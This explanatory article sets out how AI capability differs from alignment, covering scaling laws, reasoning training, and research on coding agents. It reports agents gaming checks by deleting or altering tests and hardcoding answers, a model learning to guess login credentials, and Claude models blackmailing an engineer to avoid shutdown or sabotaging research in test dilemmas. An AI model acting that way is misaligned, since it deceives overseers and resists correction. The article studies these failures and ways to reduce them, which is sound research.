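# Alignment and capabilities in AI research: what each aims at and why they are distinguished

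## What a system can do and what it tries to do

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's capability is what it can do when someone directs it at a task. Its alignment is the degree to which it tries to do what its developers or users intend. Researchers and companies also use both terms to classify their work. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems generally better at tasks, or cheaper for the same performance. Alignment research aims to make systems aligned, or to find out whether they are. Some people think alignment research should stay ahead of capabilities research, and others doubt that anyone can separate the two.

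A coding example shows the difference between what a system can do and what it tries to do. A programmer's software has a bug that makes some tests (short programs that check the software's output) fail. The programmer asks a coding agent to make the failing tests pass. The agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, with permission to edit files and run commands. It may repair the code, it may try and fail because the bug is too hard, or it may delete the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file".

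An agent that looks for the bug and cannot find it lacks capability. If it could have found the bug but deleted the tests instead, it has failed in alignment, because it used its skill on something the programmer did not want. The software remains broken in both cases, but the remedies differ. More programming skill would fix the first problem but might only make the cheating harder to spot.

| | Tries to do what the programmer wants | Tries to do something else |
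|---|---|---|
| **Able to fix the bug** | Repairs the code | Tampers with the tests, though a repair was within reach |
| **Unable to fix the bug** | Attempts a repair and fails | Tries to fake a pass, perhaps badly |

All four combinations occur in practice. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, let them edit the test files, and hid some of the tests from them. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex, running the 2025 model GPT-5, produced an honest and correct solution 77.2% of the time and an honest but wrong one 21.4% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 42.1% and 35.2%. In another 20.7% of its runs, it wrote a shortcut that fit the tests without solving the general problem. The other two combinations were rare. Google's Gemini once altered the test script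 even though its solution was correct by the original script. Claude wrote the answers to a few tests into its code three times, and in some of those runs it still failed the visible tests.

It is often hard to classify a run from its result. Gemini also deleted the test script in a handful of runs, which looks like the behavior the developer complained about. But it did so after solving the problem correctly, and Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught it to clean up its own files. Scores can mislead in the same way. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much better coding agents do on visible tests than on hidden ones across 30 large programming tasks, and treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of a scoring rule against its designer's intent. Near the top of the range, the gap widened by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase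 in program length. Some of that gap may come from honest mistakes, since Gabor and colleagues found legitimate solutions that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one because the code was slow or missed an unusual input.

Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They took problems from two established benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) and changed the tests to contradict the written description of what the program should do. They told the agents to follow the description over the tests, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version drawn from real software projects, and 2.9% in the matching version drawn from short puzzles.

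On another set of puzzles, the model's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose instruction to 1% under one that told it to stop and report any flawed test. The choice of instruction made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original, solvable problems, so it drastically changed how the model used its skill without measurably changing the skill itself. Confusion may have contributed to the cheating under the loosest instruction, which told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. But the rate stayed above 85% without the demand to pass the tests, so confusion cannot explain all of it.

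### Intent and outcome

Under the narrow definition in Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, meant this as a statement about A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, Christiano still counts A as aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. Learning more about H would make A a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned AI can also misunderstand instructions, miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

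Christiano acknowledged that the definition is imprecise. It may mean nothing for a very weak system, such as a program that cannot recognise or communicate with H. It is also unclear what counts as an AI's motive. The motive may not be the objective its developers trained it on, since evolution selected human beings for reproductive success and few people make that their aim. The meaning of "what H wants" is also unclear, and Christiano regarded working it out as part of the problem. By the time of a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano was calling alignment in this sense "intent alignment".

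Other researchers use the word more broadly. *AI alignment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, to which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed heavily, defines the topic as how to develop advanced machine intelligences such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The metaphor behind the term is a rocket that someone has to point in a particular direction once it exists. Alignment in this sense is outcome alignment, and the assistant who comes home with apples has failed by that standard.

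The choice between the two senses affects almost every later argument. A good outcome takes skill as well as good intentions, so in the outcome sense capability is part of alignment, and a more capable system is almost by definition better aligned, other things being equal. In the intent sense, whether more capable systems are better aligned is an open empirical question. Suppose a programmer wants a chess program to win. A stronger version gives him more of what he wants because it wins more often, but it is no more aligned in Christiano's sense, because the weaker version was also trying to win.

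AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, includes problems that intent alignment leaves out. A model that tries to do what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants a weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, assesses alignment in its own chapter and covers biological risk, cybersecurity, child safety and capability scores elsewhere. The two are the same model, but the version for general release has extra safeguards to stop people using it for biological weapons or cyberattacks. In the same month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered protection for users under 18, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help), encryption of the model itself, and a system that monitors the model for misbehaviour. Such monitoring can reduce harm even if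 the model's aims are bad. Christiano's definition excludes it because, like locking an AI in a secure box, it may be sensible but does not change what the AI is trying to do.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to avoid bad aims by working out what is right and then doing it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, because intelligence and goals are like two axes at right angles, where a position on one does not fix the position on the other.

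Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. In the textbook account, a rational agent chooses the action *a* with the highest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all possible outcomes *o*. P is the probability of an outcome given the action, and it depends on the agent's knowledge of the world. U is the value the agent places on that outcome, and it represents the agent's goal. A planner for curing malaria and a planner for covering the earth in paperclips would need the same knowledge of physics, economics and how people behave. A designer could turn one planner into the other by replacing only U.

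In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a 2013 defence of the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong pointed out that the thesis is trivially true for an agent with a separate slot for its goal, but that many designs, including neural networks and human beings, have no such slot. For those, he argued that rejecting the thesis has a strange implication. It means that there is some goal for which no efficient agent could exist, and that a whole society desperate to build one would be bound to fail, even with a million years to do it.

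Both philosophers hold the thesis in a modest form. Armstrong writes that, taken literally, it "is false". An agent that wants above all to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal too complicated for the agent to store cannot guide it. Setting such cases aside, he claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that this is a point about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. Armstrong thinks the main lesson for designers is that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The thesis does not imply that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often defend the modest version and then reason as if they had established a much stronger one about the chance of hostile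 AI. The criticism is fair, and estimating that chance requires evidence about how people actually build AI systems.

The best-known philosophical objection to the orthogonality thesis concerns the word "intelligence". According to Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. But the machines that worry Bostrom are supposed to exceed people in virtually every cognitive domain, and people can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this is a poor way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon argue that a general superintelligence should be able to do the same.

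Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends Bostrom but grants that a superintelligence could reflect in this way, since a system that couldn't would not meet the definition. It is less clear where the reflection would lead. Bostrom had argued that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals from change, because a future self with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. An agent that judges a proposed new goal by its current goals will tend to keep the current ones. Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes change their final goals. But to refute the modest thesis, they would need to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent must change its goals, and human examples cannot establish that.

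### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function. Large models have billions of them, though companies often keep the count secret. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count among the details that Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Mythos 5. In pretraining, the long first stage, developers run a huge amount of text through the model and adjust the parameters to raise the probabilities of the words that actually came next. Fine-tuning turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples or by rewarding good answers. One form of fine-tuning, reinforcement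 learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model toward the answers people prefer. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training.

Capability and alignment each depend on more than one stage of training. OpenAI says the reinforcement learning that teaches its models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes also helps them follow the company's guidelines. It attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

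Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing and need those values to pick out what is relevant in a problem. This is a plausible description of pretraining, and it gives some reason to expect a language model to start out closer to human concerns than Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. But further training may still change how the model behaves. Anthropic reports that some of the practice tasks for its September model accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and that the habit spread to other tasks. The model had presumably read a lot of writing that disapproves of breaking into accounts. Heylighen also considers the problem unsolved, and sees the real challenge as getting models to apply the ethical values they have learned.

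As used so far, capability and alignment describe systems. Researchers later extended the two words to their own projects, but the words fit projects less well. Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* calls this extension "a fraught endeavor", and most of the dispute over the two fields begins with it. For instance, Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to stop and call for a human when a task seemed impossible, and GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. This made the agent both safer and more useful as a product, so the work could arguably count as either alignment or capabilities research.

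## What capabilities research aims at, from GPT-2 to the models of 2026

Most capabilities research is easier to classify. If a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, translation and programming all at once, few people would dispute that it is capabilities research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the aim as making AI systems "generally better at any sort of task", and gives better reinforcement learning algorithms and more efficient language models as examples.

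The end point OpenAI names in its mission is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". It expects AGI to increase abundance, speed up the economy, add to scientific knowledge, and give everyone help with almost any mental task. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) lists more specific benefits, including helping people understand their health, speeding up work on new materials, drugs and climate models, and personalising education. It also estimates that the cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen about 40-fold a year. The benefits are a company's hopes for its own products, though OpenAI also warns of misuse, accidents and disruption to society. Anthropic says its capabilities work also produces the models its alignment researchers study. It generally doesn't publish its capabilities work because it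 doesn't want to speed up progress elsewhere.

### Skills from predicting text

In early 2019, the usual way to get a language model to do a task well was to train it further on thousands of examples of that task. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model that could, without this step, answer questions, summarise, and translate a little. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

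OpenAI attributed this to the natural demonstrations of many tasks found in varied text. For example, some web pages give a French sentence and then its English meaning, and a model that learns to predict the English has learned some translation. GPT-2 was still far behind specialised systems on such tasks. It often needed a few tries to produce a good passage, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

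*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's main advance was learning a task from examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. Someone who wants a word unscrambled can write several scrambled words with their solutions, then a new scrambled word, and leave the model to continue the pattern. This requires no programming and no further training of the model, whose parameters stay the same.

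The examples could greatly improve accuracy. In the LAMBADA benchmark, a model must predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 63% of these right. GPT-3 got 76% with no examples and 86% with several, partly because the examples made it clear that the passage needed exactly one more word. GPT-3 was also tested on artificial puzzles in which it had to remove stray punctuation from between the letters of a word. It solved about 8% with no examples, 45% with one, and 67% with a hundred.

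Brown and colleagues were unsure how much of this was new learning and how much was recognition of tasks GPT-3 had already seen in training. They thought the balance probably varied by task, since GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training but could hardly have practised their word puzzles. Oddly, GPT-3 could not spell words backwards and did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

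### The scaling laws

Before training GPT-3, OpenAI had evidence that a much larger model would predict text better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and looked for a formula that linked size to error. Some of the researchers later helped to found Anthropic, which says that these results were part of the justification for training GPT-3.

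The error they measured is called the loss. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, about 0.7 if it gave the token a probability of one half, and about 2.3 if it gave it one tenth. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text it did not see in training.

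For models with plenty of training text, Kaplan and colleagues found that

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words), and *N*c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. This is a power law, which means that multiplying *N* by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount, wherever one starts. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

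GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. For that increase, the formula multiplies the loss by 117^−0.076, or about 0.70, so it predicts a loss about 30% lower, falling from about 2.30 to 1.60. This would double the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token, from about 10% to 20%.

This calculation is idealised. The constant depends on the text and the vocabulary, and GPT-3 learned from a different mix of text. The formula also assumes that data does not run short. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the data had to grow roughly as *N*^0.74 to avoid a penalty, or about 34 times as much text for 117 times the parameters. Still, Brown and colleagues found that loss kept falling with training compute for two orders of magnitude beyond the earlier experiments, with only small deviations from the predicted curve.

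The small exponents also show why this kind of progress takes so much compute. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent for compute at about 0.050 when developers divide it optimally between model size and training. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. The law cannot hold forever, because no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor to the formula, below which the loss cannot fall. It also recommends treating any such law as a local description of the data, since the slope can differ from one range of experiments to another.

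### Chinchilla and the balance of size and data

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. One reason, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that larger models reach a given loss with fewer training tokens. For ten times the compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text.

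For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Ten times the compute should be used to train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data.

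| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat both larger models on a wide range of tasks. It also needed less compute to run because it had fewer parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the training schedule. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run goes on, and a run works best if this schedule ends when the data does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than shorter runs with matching schedules would have reached. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

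The newer formula has a separate term for each kind of shortage:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the floor on the loss. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little training data. The best split of a fixed compute budget is the point where shifting a little compute between model size and training data no longer lowers the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra. If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio satisfies (*D* / *N*)^α = *B* / *A*, so it is the same at every budget. With an exponent of 0.35 and *B* about 2.85 times *A*, the ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla.

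This was a pure capabilities result. Hoffmann and colleagues got a better model for the same money by dividing the money differently, and their method did not depend on how the model would be used.

### From lower error to useful skills

A model with a lower loss guesses the next word of a web page slightly better, which few people want for its own sake. It could in principle lower its loss by picking up trivial habits of spelling and layout, without gaining any useful skill. Brown and colleagues raised this worry themselves. To answer it, they tested GPT-3 and seven smaller versions on dozens of tasks, and found that performance on most of them improved fairly smoothly with size.

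Arithmetic improved less smoothly with model size. The version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time, while the full GPT-3, given examples, got every two-digit addition and 80% of three-digit additions right. To see whether it had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

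Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, because an answer counted only if it was exactly right. Steady improvement on each digit can then look like a jump in the score. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 70% to 95%, its chance of getting three digits right rises from about 34% to 86%, assuming that the errors are independent.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast for another reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models give to the wrong options. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most probable wrong answer 5%. A larger model might give them 20% and 25%, and so get the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model does.

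By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was trying to forecast both the model's loss and some of its skills. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, data or training compute, citing competition and safety, but it describes how OpenAI predicted the final loss shortly after training began. The researchers fitted a power law with a floor to runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute, then extended the curve. This gave a very accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

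OpenAI also used results from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a task that asked whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

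GPT-4 could take images as well as text, and it was the first of these models to do well on many professional exams. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI attributed its exam results mainly to pretraining, since RLHF had made little difference to them. But its rating on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, was below the 5th percentile of competitors.

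### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Brown and colleagues had expected pure text prediction to run into limits. The loss weights every token equally, so an error in a medicine's dose counts no more than an error in an adjective. They also thought that useful systems might be better understood as taking actions toward a goal than as making predictions. They suggested, among other things, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

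OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve these chains, and reported that the model learned to break hard steps into easier ones, correct its mistakes, and try another approach when one failed. The gains were largest in subjects like mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for top American high school mathematics students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. On Codeforces, o1 reached the 89th percentile.

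OpenAI gave few details of the training. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the method requires hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough compute. The first version, R1-Zero, learned without human examples of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that its rewards came from simple rules. To check an answer, a program compared it with the known one or ran the model's code. Another rule rewarded the model for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

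The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question. If two of eight attempts succeed, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make those two chains of thought more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight fail, the algorithm learns nothing from the comparison, so the questions have to be hard but within the model's ability. Over many rounds, R1-Zero began to check its own work and reconsider its approach without being shown how.

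This method depends on answers that a computer can check, so it works best in mathematics and programming. There is usually no comparable rule for judging whether an essay is good or advice is wise. Human judges strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. DeepSeek reported that R1 was not a great improvement over its previous model on software engineering benchmarks. In a later stage of training, DeepSeek also gave the final version of R1 rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from models of human preferences.

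Reasoning models also changed what it means to measure capability. Their results depend on how much compute they use on each question, so a result means little without the test conditions. o1's accuracy on the AIME rose from 74% with one attempt per problem to 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI also trained a version for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With the usual 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, about average for the human contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

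### Agents and the results of late 2026

DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. An agent can, because its developers put the model in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next command. This lets the agent work on a task for hours, but errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of success and no mistake can be repaired, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. An agent that corrects its mistakes can do much better, so the self-correction that models learn through reinforcement learning is especially valuable here.

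In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that in a few years AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing tasks that take more than an hour. The company expected systems capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had formalised the long and difficult proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it in a form that a computer can check line by line.

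Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* show the same progress over a longer period. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the benchmark's 2,500 questions, on more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 experts because leading models were already scoring above 90% on older benchmarks. One question is how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. In early 2025, o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model of 2026, reached 53% according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions.

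The rise is very large, but the first scores were low partly because Phan and colleagues sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. The questions have also been public since 2025, so some may have entered training data. Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions to detect this.

The exam's questions have short, known answers, and Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy alone would not show that a model could do research independently. The black hole results are better evidence of that ability, since nobody had the answers in advance.

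### What the training leaves unspecified

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems teaches it to produce answers that pass the check. Neither objective measures whether the output is what a user wants. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. Replies are a plausible continuation of the text, so this was not a mistake by the standard of its training. The model could write convincing news articles, and did so once the prompt included three examples.

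That mismatch was harmless and easy to fix. Reinforcement learning creates a more serious one, because a model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task. OpenAI saw this behavior, called reward hacking, in its tests of o1. More compute or a better algorithm can make the model better at earning the reward without bringing the reward closer to what people want.

Benchmark scores have a similar limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, a confident wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero. Phan and colleagues therefore asked models separately how sure they were, and found that the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

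A benchmark has set questions and a rule for marking them, and it measures what a model can do under those conditions. Researchers can ask a model how confident it is in its answers during the test, but it is much harder to find out how the model behaves when nobody is checking. Two models could get the same score and use the same skills quite differently on a task that no one will ever mark.

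## What alignment research aims at

Alignment research aims to produce AI systems that do what people intend, even in situations that their training did not cover and their overseers cannot check. It matters most for tasks where nobody will check the results. It also aims to give people good reason to believe that a system will behave as intended, because an unaligned system could appear aligned until someone relied on it.

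*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, divides the aim into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means that the AI tries to accomplish the goal someone has set for it, which includes trying to understand what people want. This is close to Christiano's intent alignment. Value alignment is broader and means that the AI holds to a set of high-level principles and acts reasonably when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run, and wants future AIs to keep human values whether or not they believe people are watching.

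Much of the worry concerns future systems. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, is especially concerned with "dangerous inputs", situations where an AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers cannot practice on real situations of this kind, because a single failure might be irreversible. They have to train and test the system in situations where mistakes do little harm, and they need its good behavior to carry over to the dangerous ones.

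Alignment research has four tasks: specifying what an AI system should do, making that behavior carry over to new situations, supervising work that is too hard for people to judge, and verifying the result.

### Specifying what is wanted

People cannot list everything they want. A programmer who asks a coding agent to make the tests pass may not think to add that it should not edit the test file. Longer lists of rules are also more likely to contain rules that conflict. An assistant that must respect its users' privacy and also prevent harm may be unable to do both when a user mentions a plan to hurt someone.

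RLHF specifies the desired behavior only through people's ratings, so the model picks up the raters' weaknesses. In 2023, Anthropic reported that human feedback contributes to sycophancy, a tendency to give inaccurate answers that please the user. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced an alternative that trains a model on explicit principles written in a document called the constitution.

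One advantage of a written document is that researchers can search it for faults. In 2025, Anthropic reported on more than 300,000 queries that forced models from four companies to choose between competing values. The models had noticeably different priorities, and the queries exposed thousands of cases where the companies' specifications contradicted themselves or were ambiguous. Developers can fix such faults, but they will not foresee every case, so a model will always have to apply its principles to situations the document does not mention.

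### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a perfect specification would not guarantee an aligned system, because different goals can lead to the same behavior on the training tasks. When they do, the scores can't distinguish the goal the designers intended from the others.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest small demonstration. It used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were tiny by current standards, and each took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor.

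Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route. Its only input was the pixels on the screen, and it earned points only by touching the coin, which was worth 10. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level.

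The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, a failure in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the CoinRun agent scored badly on the measure used to train it, and that measure was not flawed.

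To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. If its goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. A second part of the agent's small neural network estimated how much reward to expect from each position. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. So one part of the network had learned to substitute moving right for the coin, and the other had substituted the wall. Someone who examined only the estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

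In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not established whether color or shape mattered.

The formal definition compares two explanations of a path, τ. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some goal, and the other treats it as a device that reacts to what is in front of it by fixed rules. The probability of the path under the agent explanation is

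*p*agt(τ) = Σ *p*agt(τ | *R*) × η(*R*)

where the sum runs over every possible reward function *R*, and η(*R*) is the probability given to *R* in advance. A similar sum over possible devices gives *p*dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward is low in the new situation and *p*agt(τ) is on average greater than *p*dev(τ).

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on paths they constructed on a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a 99.99% probability that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from an agent pursuing a goal, compared with 6.7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. The method therefore distinguished pursuing a wrong goal from incompetence. But it requires a list of all the goals a system might have, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger and more complex settings.

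Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by training further on the altered levels, without any reward information from them.

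The first two remedies depended on knowing which coincidence to break. CoinRun's designers knew because they had put the coin on the right, but the developers of a language model do not know all the coincidences in the text and practice tasks they use, and more training of the same kind will not reveal them. More practice on the original levels might have made the CoinRun agent faster and safer, but it would not have taught it to pursue the coin.

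### Making good behavior carry over

Language models can fail in a similar way when they move from conversation to action. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did something seriously wrong in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this behavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models and compared ways to train it out.

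The researchers concluded that the safety training had a gap because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted as an agent with access to a company's email. They think the model fell back in this unfamiliar setting on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about badly behaved AIs. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

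In their main experiments, Kutasov and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often each copy blackmailed someone, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime in three scenarios that gave it the chance.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
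| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the reasoned examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues showed the model about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in nearly the same situation, and were surprised that the rate of misbehavior fell by only a third. The examples worked much better when the AI in them also explained why the tempting option was wrong.

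In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant helped the user think it through. The model never faced that choice itself. Although this data looked much less like the test than the direct examples did, it worked as well as the largest set of them with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without that step the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

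Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of the models, in which direct training on the dilemmas had not reduced misbehavior and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Direct training is therefore risky because it removes the warning sign and leaves much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

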